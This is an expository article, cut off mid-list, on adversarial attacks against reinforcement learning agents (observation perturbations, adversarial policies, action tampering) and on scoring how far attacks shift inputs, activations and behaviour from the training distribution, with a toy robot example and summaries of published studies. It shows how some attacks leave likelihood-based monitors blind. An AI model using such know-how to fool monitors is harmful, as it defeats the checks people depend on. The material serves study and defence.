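# Measuring how far adversarial inputs push a reinforcement learning agent off its training distribution

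## Agents, attacks and distances between distributions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. It has produced programs that beat champions at Go and play video games at a professional level, and researchers also apply it to driving and mobile robots. An adversarial attack on an agent is a change to its inputs or surroundings, chosen to make the agent perform badly.

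During training, an agent learns from situations that its own behaviour brings about. When an attack succeeds, a natural explanation is that it pushed the agent "off its training distribution", into situations unlike the ones it learned from. That phrase has several possible meanings, and researchers have tried to measure the shift in the agent's inputs, its neural network's activations, the states it visits and the actions it takes. A large shift does not by itself show that the agent is failing.

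### The agent and its task

At each moment the environment has a *state*, which is all the facts that affect what happens next, such as the position and speed of the ball and paddles in the video game Pong. The agent receives an *observation* that may reveal all or only part of the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it, so the same image of a door could come from many different places.

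The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be deterministic or random. If it is random, $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$. After each action, the agent receives a reward and the environment moves to a new state. The probabilities of the possible new states depend on the old state and the action, and are called the environment's *dynamics*. The whole record of states, observations, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*.

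The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting is equivalent to a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the interaction ends at the next step. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and steps of a tenth of a second, the agent has a horizon of about two seconds.

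Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights. Ordinary supervised learning uses a fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning the training algorithm and even the random starting weights affect which states and actions the agent encounters, as Huang, Papernot and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). Two agents trained on the same task can therefore learn from quite different experience.

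### Three ways to attack a trained agent

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. This section covers only attacks on a policy that has finished training and stays fixed during the attack, which rules out two of these targets. Corrupting the rewards during training produces a bad policy from the start, and tampering with the network's weights replaces one policy with another. The attacker can still act through the environment, the observations and the actions. The agent under attack is called the *victim*.

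**Altering observations.** An *observation attack* changes what the victim observes but leaves the current true state unchanged. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalise this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is $s$, the attacker presents $\nu(s)$, so the victim draws its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, while the environment moves on from $s$. The attacker must choose $\nu(s)$ from a set $B(s)$, for instance all positions within the error of a satellite-navigation receiver. Without such a limit the problem can become trivial. The attack can still affect later true states, because a wrong action leads to a different next state, and over many steps the victim may reach states it would never have reached without the attack.

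Huang and colleagues gave the early demonstration on trained policies, and by their own account the first. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three training algorithms, known as DQN, TRPO and A3C. Each agent's input was the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack, the fast gradient sign method, starts from a loss $J$ that grows as the policy puts less weight on the action it currently favours. It then shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises that loss:

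$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

In many cases, $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the agent's score by half or more. This value is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image (1/255, or roughly 0.004), and Huang and colleagues report that the altered images are indistinguishable from the originals in that format.

A second version of the attack concentrated the same total change on the few pixels that mattered most. An input of $4 \times 84 \times 84$ pixels has 28,224 numbers, so at $\epsilon = 0.001$ the total change is about 28, enough to turn some 28 pixels from black to white. This version did the most damage. In Pong, the best such change added a fake ball below the real one. Attackers without access to the victim's weights could compute the change on another network trained for the same task, and for most games this still lowered scores significantly,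 though by less. The sample is modest. Each result averages ten runs per policy, with at most three policies for each game and algorithm, all from among the top performers. But scores dropped in every game and with every algorithm, and DQN was the most vulnerable.

According to *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025), most existing attacks perturb observations within a size limit, which requires real-time access to the agent.

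**Acting as another agent.** An attacker often has no such access. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied simulated robot games in *Adversarial Policies*. They point out that a pedestrian or another driver can change what a self-driving car's camera records only by moving about in the world, and that neither can add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. An *adversarial policy* controls another agent in the same environment and is trained to make the victim fail. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment and train against it by ordinary reinforcement learning. This kind of attack changes the true state of the environment, and the victim's observations remain accurate.

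**Altering actions or dynamics.** The last channel lies between the victim's decision and its consequence. The attacker may replace or distort the action after the victim has chosen it. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such method, by Lee and colleagues, which spreads its interference over several time steps as well as over the parts of the action. Or the attacker may change how the world responds. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes attackers that inject forces or shift physical parameters at each step from those that pick a parameter setting, typically once per episode. The second kind often gives more plausible worlds. (The same work applies the name "adversarial policy" to any attacker trained by reinforcement learning, including one that edits observations. The narrower sense,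 another agent sharing the environment, is the one in use here.)

### Three distances

Let $P$ be the *reference distribution*, which the researcher estimates from training or from runs without an attack, and let $Q$ be the corresponding distribution under attack. A *shift score* is any number meant to measure how far an input, a trajectory or a behaviour lies from $P$. Many shift scores build on one of three distances. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) collects their definitions.

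*Total variation distance* is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The sum applies when one can list the outcomes. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and rises to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75 are 0.25 apart. Gibbs and Su warn that some authors leave out the factor of one half, which doubles every value.

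*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with the expectation taken under the first distribution:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With natural logarithms and the same two coins, the divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is 0.144, and in the other direction it is 0.131. The difference is larger when only one of the distributions gives an outcome zero probability. If $P$ is the fair coin and $Q$ always lands heads, $D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is infinite because $Q$ gives tails zero probability, whereas $D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is 0.69. If $P$ is instead the reference distribution and $Q$ the distribution under attack, $D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is infinite when the attack produces anything, however rarely, that has zero probability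 under $P$. $D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is infinite when the attack completely prevents something that used to occur.

*Wasserstein distance* is the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\text{couplings}} \mathbb{E}\,[\,d(X,Y)\,]$$

A coupling is a way of pairing outcomes $X$ from $P$ with outcomes $Y$ from $Q$, and the researcher must choose $d$, the distance between outcomes. The result is in the units of $d$, so for the same pair of image distributions it is 255 times larger when brightness is measured from 0 to 255 than when it is measured from 0 to 1.

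*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives an example in which total variation, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance behave differently. It compares points spread evenly along a vertical line segment with the same segment moved sideways by $\theta$. For any nonzero $\theta$, the two segments share no points, so total variation is 1 and KL divergence is infinite in both directions, but the Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$. Tiny changes to images can have the same effect. If an attack on a fixed set of Atari frames changes no pixel by more than 0.001, pairing each frame with its attacked version shows that the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.001, where $d$ is the largest change in any pixel. Total variation for the same frames could be as high as 1, if no attacked frame exactly matches an original.

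Total variation is never more than $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, an inequality that Zhang and colleagues rely on, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation. But KL divergence can be large even when total variation is small. For example, an attack that shows the agent something entirely new one time in a thousand, and otherwise changes nothing, has a total variation of 0.001 and an infinite $D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$.

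### A robot with one sensor

A small invented problem makes it possible to work all of this out by hand. A robot stands before a path, which is clear with probability 0.9 and blocked with probability 0.1. It has one decision to make. "Go" earns +1 if the path is clear and −10 if it is blocked, and "stop" earns 0 either way. The robot's sensor reads "clear" or "blocked", and without an attack the reading is right. The trained robot goes on "clear" and stops on "blocked", which gives it an average return of

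$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

No policy can do better. There is only one step, so the discount factor has no effect. Murphy uses the term "contextual bandit" for problems of this kind, in which actions earn rewards but do not affect which situation comes next.

Now let an attacker control the reading. The path itself stays as it is, so all four of the following are observation attacks.

SWAP always shows the robot the opposite of the truth. The robot stops whenever the path is clear and goes whenever it is blocked, so it averages $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-10) = -1.0$.

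ALWAYS-BLOCKED shows "blocked" whatever the state. The robot never moves and earns 0.

MATCHED, the *matched attack*, makes the sensor read "clear" whenever the path is blocked, and "blocked" in a random one ninth of the cases where it is clear. False "clear" readings occur with probability 0.1, and so do false "blocked" readings, since $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.1$. The sensor therefore still reads "clear" nine times in ten, as it did before the attack. The robot goes on a clear path with probability 0.8 and on a blocked one with probability 0.1, so its expected reward is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-10) = -0.2$.

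REPAINT leaves the readings correct but shows each in a colour that never occurred in training. We assume this robot's policy does not depend on colour, so the robot acts as before and earns 0.9.

| Attack | When the path is clear | When the path is blocked | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | goes | stops | 0.9 |
| SWAP | stops | goes | −1.0 |
| ALWAYS-BLOCKED | stops | stops | 0 |
| MATCHED | goes in 8 cases of 9 | goes | −0.2 |
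| REPAINT | goes | stops | 0.9 |

SWAP is the strongest attack possible on this robot because it causes the worse action in both states. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar attack in a toy environment with three states, where an attacker misreports each state as another. The policy that is best without an attack earns nothing under this one, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected. Similarly, a robot that ignores its sensor and tosses a fair coin earns −0.05 on average with or without SWAP, which is poor but far better than the −1.0 our robot earns under SWAP. MATCHED is weaker than SWAP but leaves the overall frequency of readings unchanged. REPAINT requires extending Zhang and colleagues' definition slightly so that $\nu(s)$ can range over a larger set of observations, because their attacker substitutes one state for another and a new colour corresponds to no state.

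Which of the four make the robot *fail* depends on whether failure is defined as a stated loss of return or a stated bad event, and this has to be decided beforehand. If failure means any loss of average return, SWAP, ALWAYS-BLOCKED and MATCHED all cause it, with losses of 1.9, 0.9 and 1.1. If failure means driving into a blocked path, SWAP and MATCHED each cause it in one run in ten, and ALWAYS-BLOCKED never does. REPAINT causes no failure by either definition.

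## What it means to be off the training distribution

The claim that an attack moved an agent off its training distribution doesn't specify what moved or what it moved away from. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) report in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that earlier studies of reinforcement learning never agreed on a definition of "out of distribution". One reason is that the studies considered different causes, including randomness in the environment, altered observations, unfamiliar states and changed physics. Detectors built for one cause can miss another. According to the paper, methods based on uncertainty in estimates of future reward miss altered observations, and methods based on changed transitions miss unfamiliar states.

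### What can move

At least six things can shift, separately or together:

- *An observation.* One frame of Pong contains a colour that never appeared in training.
- *A transition*, meaning a state, the action taken there and the state that follows. The ball leaves the paddle at an angle that the training game never produced.
- *A history* of observations and actions. A robot drives straight down a corridor that has one red door, and passes a red door twice.
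- *The activations*, which are the numbers that the units inside the network compute from an input.
- *The true states visited.* The agent spends its time in parts of the game that it used to avoid.
- *The actions.* A car that used to brake once a minute now brakes every few seconds.

Prashant and colleagues define two kinds of shift. In a "state-based" shift, the agent reaches a state that it encountered too rarely in training. In an "environment-based" shift, the states are the same but the transition probabilities differ. They say perturbed inputs can cause an environment-based shift. For an observation attack, this is true only from the agent's perspective, because the attack changes the dynamics the agent observes but not the environment's actual dynamics.

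### From the input to the return

When Huang and colleagues' attack succeeds in Pong, the altered pixels change the network's activations, which change the agent's action, so the paddle ends up in the wrong place and the agent loses a point. The effect of the shift can stop at any of these steps. If the network first converts colours to greyscale, a new colour of the same brightness doesn't change the activations. If the activations do change, the agent may still choose the same action. If the paddle moves the wrong way while the ball is far away, the agent has time to correct it. And a robot may take an unfamiliar route to its goal and still collect the same reward.

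A shift can start at different points between the environment's true state and the agent's action. An adversarial policy shifts the true state, and the victim observes that state accurately. An attacker who replaces the victim's chosen action does not change the victim's observation or activations at that moment.

For the early links there is an exact rule. Suppose the victim has a fixed policy and no memory. Its activations then depend only on the observation, and its action depends only on the activations (and perhaps on chance). Total variation distance can only shrink along the way:

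$$d_{TV}(\text{actions}) \le d_{TV}(\text{activations}) \le d_{TV}(\text{observations})$$

This is because every event in the activations corresponds to a set of observations that produce it, so any difference between the two distributions in the activations is already present in the observations. The rule does not limit the size of a change. A difference of 0.001 per pixel can become a large difference in the activations, and adversarial attacks depend on this. The rule also does not apply beyond the action, because the reward and the next state depend on the true state as well. Under MATCHED, the readings and the actions keep their usual frequencies, but the robot sometimes goes at the wrong time and its return falls.

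Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, attacked an agent by adding one small, fixed pattern to every frame. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal model of a task such as an Atari game.) Korkmaz counted the agent's actions in a clean episode, its actions under attack, and the actions it would have chosen during the attacked episode if it had seen the true frames.

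In RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot, the would-be actions had nearly the same frequencies as in a clean episode, but the actual actions had different frequencies. With patterns computed from the same game, these agents' scores fell by 52% to 96% of the range between the clean score and the score for choosing the worst action every time. In Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, the would-be actions changed a great deal too. Because the policy was fixed, the agent must have been visiting different states. In CrazyClimber it got stuck in one state, where almost any other action would probably have freed it. The agent may also have visited different states in RoadRunner, despite the nearly unchanged frequencies, because different states can call for the same mix of actions.

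### What a monitor can see

An observation attack can change the distribution of observations without changing the distribution of true states. Under SWAP, the path is still clear nine times in ten, but the sensor reads "clear" only one time in ten. A monitor connected to the sensor receives readings whose distribution has shifted by a total variation distance of 0.8. A researcher who runs the robot in simulation can also log the path's true state, whose distribution has not changed.

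Under ALWAYS-BLOCKED, the monitor receives an unbroken run of "blocked" readings, exactly as it would if every path really were blocked. Stopping is the right response when every path is blocked, but it is usually a mistake under the attack. No score computed from the readings alone can distinguish the two cases, so the monitor needs another source of information, such as a second sensor that the attacker does not control.

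In a task with many steps, wrong actions also alter the later true states, so the monitor measures a mixture of the attacker's changes and their consequences.

### Choosing the reference

A researcher could take the reference distribution from all the data the agent met in training or from runs of the finished policy. For an agent trained by self-play, which means playing copies of itself, often including older ones, the reference could also come from games against the whole pool of opponents. The same input can be off one of these distributions but not another.

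Prashant and colleagues define state-based shift by what the agent encountered during training, but they train their detector on runs of the finished policy. They treat high speeds in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, as off-distribution because the trained policy rarely reaches them. An agent still learning to land has presumably hit the ground at speed many times. If so, the full training data includes many fast descents, even though they are rare in the finished policy's runs.

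Conversely, the finished policy's normal runs can include states that are absent from the training data. Many agents take some random actions during training to explore. Once a researcher switches these off, the agent may survive longer and reach a level of the game that it never saw in training.

When an agent trains against a pool of opponents, the training distribution also depends on how often it plays each one. Suppose a position arises in half of the games against one early copy of the agent, and this copy supplies one game in a hundred. The position then occurs in 0.5% of the games in the pool, and perhaps never when the finished agent plays itself. The pool is the right reference for checking whether the agent ever had a chance to learn the position. A monitor meant to notice strange opponents works better with the finished agent's recent games as its reference, although it will then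 also flag opponents that are unusual but harmless.

Whatever the choice, two clean samples from the same reference will differ somewhat. The difference can be large, as Korkmaz (2024) found in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For each frame, Korkmaz computed the direction $g$ in pixel space that most quickly weakens the policy's preference for its current action. For a set of frames $S$, let $L(S)$ be the average of $gg^{\top}$, and let $v_S$ be the single direction of unit length that best fits all of these. A score from 0 to 1 then compares a second set $S'$ with the first:

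$$\Lambda(S',S) = \frac{v_{S'}^{\top} L(S)\, v_{S'}}{v_S^{\top} L(S)\, v_S}$$

A score of 1 means that the leading direction from $S'$ fits the frames in $S$ as well as their own leading direction does. Between two clean sets of runs, the score was 0.99 in Freeway but 0.49 in Pong. Applying JPEG compression to Pong's frames also gave 0.49, which would look like a substantial effect of compression without the clean comparison. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the agent's action, lowered the score in Pong to 0.04.

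### Outside the support, or only rare

The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes it can produce. REPAINT takes the robot outside the support of its training readings because the new colour had probability zero in training. ALWAYS-BLOCKED keeps the robot inside the support, since it only makes the reading "blocked" more frequent than it was in training. A test that flags only readings outside the support therefore detects REPAINT, which does no harm, and misses ALWAYS-BLOCKED, which makes the robot lose its entire return.

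In practice, a sample can rarely settle whether something lies outside the support. If an event has a probability of one in a million, the chance that a million independent observations all miss it is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 0.37$$

Frames from the same game are far from independent, so they cover less variety than the same number of independent frames would. With camera images, hardly any new image exactly matches an old one, so a researcher has to decide how similar two images must be to count as the same, or fit a model that assigns a probability density to new images.

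Rarity is also easy to confuse with unpredictability. Prashant and colleagues adopt a rule that flags a transition when the next state is too likely to differ from the one expected from training. If a step depends on a fair coin that the agent saw tossed thousands of times in training, the rule with a strict threshold flags the step even though the outcomes and their frequencies have not changed. They intend this because they want a warning wherever the agent has little control over what happens next, but having little control is different from being off the training distribution.

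### Hard cases

Suppose a car's camera feed starts to arrive half a second late. Every frame is genuine and the frames arrive in the usual order, but when the car turns its wheel, the next few frames still show it going straight. A record of frames together with actions would show the shift, though the frames alone might look normal at first. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of an observation attack does not cover this case, because their $\nu(s)$ depends only on the current true state and a late frame depends on an earlier one.

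In games, a position can be legal but almost never occur in play. For example, two strong chess programs would practically never reach a position in which one side has promoted three pawns to knights. That position is within the set of legal positions but, for practical purposes, outside every reference distribution based on play. The same can be true of positions that an attacker seeks out against a Go program. However, how rarely a position occurs is a poor guide to its difficulty, since a victim that has the extra knights will probably win easily.

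If an agent sees ordinary Pong frames in an impossible order, with the ball jumping back and forth between the left and right edges, the agent's design determines whether any single input is abnormal. Huang and colleagues' agents took four frames at once as input, so the jumping ball would appear within a single observation. An agent that received one frame at a time and had no memory would see only normal inputs. For that agent, the shift exists only in the transitions and the history, and it would take its usual action for each frame.

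### Do adversarial inputs leave the region of natural data?

All of this assumes we can tell where the training distribution ends. Researchers disagree about whether an image with tiny adversarial changes falls inside or outside it. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which label pictures but take no actions.

According to one account, natural images form a thin region, or *manifold*, in the space of all possible pixel values. Training constrains the network on the manifold but leaves its behaviour elsewhere more or less arbitrary, and an attack moves the image a short way off the manifold. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) supports this account with measurements on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each stored as 3,072 numbers. Starting from random noise, the researchers adjusted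 the pixels until a network was more than 90% confident that the image belonged to a given class, such as cats. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. A second estimation method gave at least 500 for the generated images and about 20 for the photographs. The second comparison is safer, because a thin but curved surface can also spread out in many directions, which would inflate the first estimate.

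If a network classifies almost any kind of noise as a cat after a slight adjustment, then every photograph of a dog is close to images the network classifies as cats. In a simplified geometric model, Salvatore and colleagues calculate that the expected squared distance from a random image to the region of images assigned to one class drops from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises to the maximum. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better. This shows that each natural image has many unnatural images nearby, but not where a particular attack ends up.

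The rival account says that attacks exploit something real in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful but fragile if it agrees with the label on average and a permitted change $\delta$ can reverse this:

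$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] < 0$$

The robot's sensor reading is similarly fragile. It predicts the state of the path perfectly until an attacker can flip the reading.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a network mistook it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the wrong classes at random and 43.7% when they had always relabelled each class as the same wrong class, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. The second result is stronger evidence, because the visible content of each class was consistently paired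 with the wrong label. The new network must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also held for real photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that several research groups, some of them sceptical at first, replicated and extended these findings.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The fragile features of a cat and the visible shape of a dog both occur in natural photographs, but they may never occur together. An attacked image can therefore consist of familiar features and still lie outside the natural region. Ilyas and colleagues also allow that some attacks use no predictive features.

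Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how often attacks exploit a "bug" in one particular network. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' outputs. If it did, the attack had probably altered a feature that all the networks had learned from the data; otherwise, they called it a bug of the original network. They scored the change in the copies' outputs so that 1 corresponds to the typical difference between natural images of the two classes. The share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 was 64% when each pixel could change by at most one grey level out of 255, but only 0.2% when the limit was eight.

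Two other tests separated the groups. After small rotations, crops and similar changes, ordinary attacks still worked about 95% of the time, but attacks designed not to affect the copies mostly stopped working, and 86% of those images returned to their original label. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the retraining experiment with these non-transferring attacks, accuracy on real photographs fell to 11.3% for random wrong labels and 7.8% for fixed ones, about the same as guessing.

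An attack supports the fragile-features account if it transfers to independently trained networks, survives small distortions and can teach a new network something true. An attack that does none of these things looks like a flaw in one network, and arbitrary behaviour away from the data explains it better. The link between dimension and robustness doesn't clearly favour either account, since a network that learned to ignore fragile features might also have lower-dimensional regions.

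### Evidence from Atari agents

In reinforcement learning, a frame has no correct label, so a changed action may be harmless or even an improvement. Korkmaz therefore defined a *high-sensitivity direction* as one in which a small change, added to every frame, greatly lowers the expected return, while a random change of the same size has hardly any effect.

Korkmaz looked for such directions by computing an attack on one randomly chosen frame and then adding the same pattern to every frame of a different episode, in the same game or another. One set of patterns came from the Carlini–Wagner method, and another from an elastic-net variant that concentrates the change in fewer pixels. The table shows the damage on the scale described earlier, where 0 is the clean score and 1 is the score for always choosing the worst action. Each figure is an average over ten episodes.

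| Game under attack | Elastic-net, same game | Elastic-net, other game | Carlini–Wagner, same game | Carlini–Wagner, other game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
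| Pong | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

With the elastic-net method, a pattern computed from one frame of one game seriously harmed agents' performance in every other game tested. Korkmaz concludes that the agents learn related fragile features across games. The Carlini–Wagner patterns support this much less well, because those taken from another game did no more harm than random noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. The changes in action also offer tentative support. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions went to a single action, as one would expect if the pattern imitated a cue for it, though the figure was only 19% in TimePilot.

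Transfer between games is weaker evidence than the retraining experiment with photographs. These agents all belong to the DQN family, so they may share weaknesses that come mostly from their similar networks and training methods rather than from the games. A closer parallel would be to train a new agent only on attacked frames, each labelled with the action that the attack induced, and test whether it can play the unaltered game.

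Korkmaz's two papers also differ on whether ordinary agents and agents trained to resist attacks share the same weaknesses. In the 2021 experiments, patterns computed from ordinary agents were used against agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method for resisting attacks. They did damage of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong, which Korkmaz took as a sign that both kinds of agent share fragile features. In the 2024 paper, Korkmaz found no overlap between the most sensitive pixels of the two kinds of agent. The results may be compatible, because the 2021 experiments measured lost score and the 2024 ones compared only the direction in which each agent was most sensitive. A pattern can do a great deal of harm without lying along that direction.

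## How probable the inputs and internal activations are

One way to measure how far an input lies from the reference distribution is to fit a probability model to the reference data and compute how probable the input is under that model. The usual score is the *negative log-likelihood*:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(x) = -\log p_\theta(x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the fitted parameters. For inputs that can be listed, $p_\theta(x)$ is a probability. For inputs that vary continuously, such as joint angles, it is a density, or probability per unit of volume. A density can exceed 1, so the score can be negative, and only differences between scores matter. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, and a difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

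### Likelihood in the sensor example

Suppose a researcher knows exactly how often the robot's sensor reads "clear" (0.9) and "blocked" (0.1) without an attack. Every "clear" reading then has a log-likelihood of $\ln 0.9 = -0.11$, and every "blocked" reading has $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$. Averaging over many unattacked runs gives

$$0.9 \times (-0.11) + 0.1 \times (-2.30) \approx -0.33$$

Under SWAP the two frequencies change places, and the average falls to −2.08.

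| Attack | Mean log-likelihood of the readings | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.33 | 0.9 |
| MATCHED | −0.33 | −0.2 |
| SWAP | −2.08 | −1.0 |
| ALWAYS-BLOCKED | −2.30 | 0 |
| REPAINT | −∞ | 0.9 |

The researcher can't detect MATCHED from the likelihood of the readings, however many readings they collect. REPAINT gets the worst possible score even though it is harmless. ALWAYS-BLOCKED scores a little worse than SWAP but harms the robot less than half as much.

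The infinite score for REPAINT depends on the model. If the researcher had reserved one millionth of the probability for readings absent from the training data, the log-likelihood would be about −13.8, and a different fraction would give a different number.

The average score also mixes two quantities. If $P$ is the reference distribution and $Q$ the distribution under attack,

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log P(x)] = H(Q) + D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

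The *entropy* $H(Q) = -\sum_x Q(x) \log Q(x)$ measures how varied the attacked readings are and doesn't involve the reference. Under SWAP, the entropy is 0.33 and the KL divergence is 1.76. If another attacker always shows "clear", the entropy drops to 0 and the KL divergence is only 0.11, so the mean log-likelihood is −0.11, which is higher than without an attack. The robot then drives into every blocked path and earns −0.1 on average. A monitor that raises an alarm only when likelihood is low would miss this attack.

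### Fitting a model to real observations

For camera images or joint readings, which hardly ever recur exactly, the researcher has to assume something about the shape of the reference data.

**Kernel density estimation** places a small Gaussian bump on each of the $n$ reference points and averages them:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}(x;\, x_i,\, h^2 I)$$

$\mathcal{N}(x; \mu, \Sigma)$ is the Gaussian density with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $h$ is the width of the bump around each reference point. The method assumes that a point close to any reference point is normal, and that distance counts equally in every direction. Every new input looks abnormal if $h is too small, and almost everything looks normal if it is too large. *When Not to Classify* (2017), an early work on detecting attacks on image classifiers, used the width that maximized the likelihood of the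 training data. This only works if one leaves each point out of its own density estimate, because otherwise the likelihood grows without limit as $h$ shrinks to zero.

**A Gaussian mixture** uses a few large clouds instead of many small bumps:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

The weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The mixture assumes that the data form $K$ roughly elliptical clusters. *When Not to Classify* chose $K$ using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. *Back to the Manifold* (2022) used such a mixture for a robot that handles objects. A network takes the initial scene as input and outputs a mixture describing where the robot was during training. If the robot strays, a recovery policy moves it in the direction that increases the density fastest.

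**The Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a point lies from the mean in units of the data's own spread. Its square is

$$M(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

For a single Gaussian, the negative log-likelihood is $M/2$ plus a constant, where $M$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the two scores rank all inputs identically. Using a single Gaussian is a strong assumption, because activations can form several clusters. For example, one of a network's activations might average −5 when the ball is on the left and +5 when it is on the right, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. If the two cases are equally common, the overall mean is 0, so 0 has the smallest possible Mahalanobis distance even though it hardly ever occurs. Under a mixture of two Gaussians, 0 has a log-density of −13.4, compared with −1.6 at the centre of either cluster.

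*A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduces this problem by fitting one Gaussian per action to the outputs of the policy network's second-to-last layer. The last layer converts these outputs into action probabilities with a formula called the softmax. The argument for Gaussians is that if the outputs for each action were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the correct action probabilities would have exactly the softmax form. But other distributions lead to the same form, so the softmax doesn't show that the outputs are Gaussian. The method also fits a separate covariance for each action, which would break the match even for Gaussian data. The choice of Gaussians therefore has to be justified by how well the detector works.

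**Reconstruction error** avoids fitting a density. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, add random noise to an input and have a network $D$, which they trained to remove noise from the reference data, restore the original:

$$E(x) = \lVert x - D(x + \sigma\varepsilon) \rVert$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is its scale. Wang and colleagues flag an input if its error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. A threshold at the 95th percentile, for example, flags 5% of the training data. The method assumes that the network restores unfamiliar inputs less accurately than familiar ones, which may not hold for very simple inputs, such as a blank screen. The detector was designed for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, with no attacker involved. In training, an unfamiliar action earns a bonus if it is expected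 to lead to a familiar state at least as valuable as the one the best familiar action would reach.

### What happened to the activations of attacked robots

Researchers can apply any of these scores to a network's activations instead of its inputs. For the sensor robot, this removes the false alarm under REPAINT if the network discards colour, but it still does not detect MATCHED.

Gleave and colleagues tested the likelihood of activations in 2019 as part of their study of adversarial policies. Their victims were simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained for four two-player games:

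- In *Kick and Defend*, a humanoid robot takes a penalty kick against a humanoid goalkeeper.
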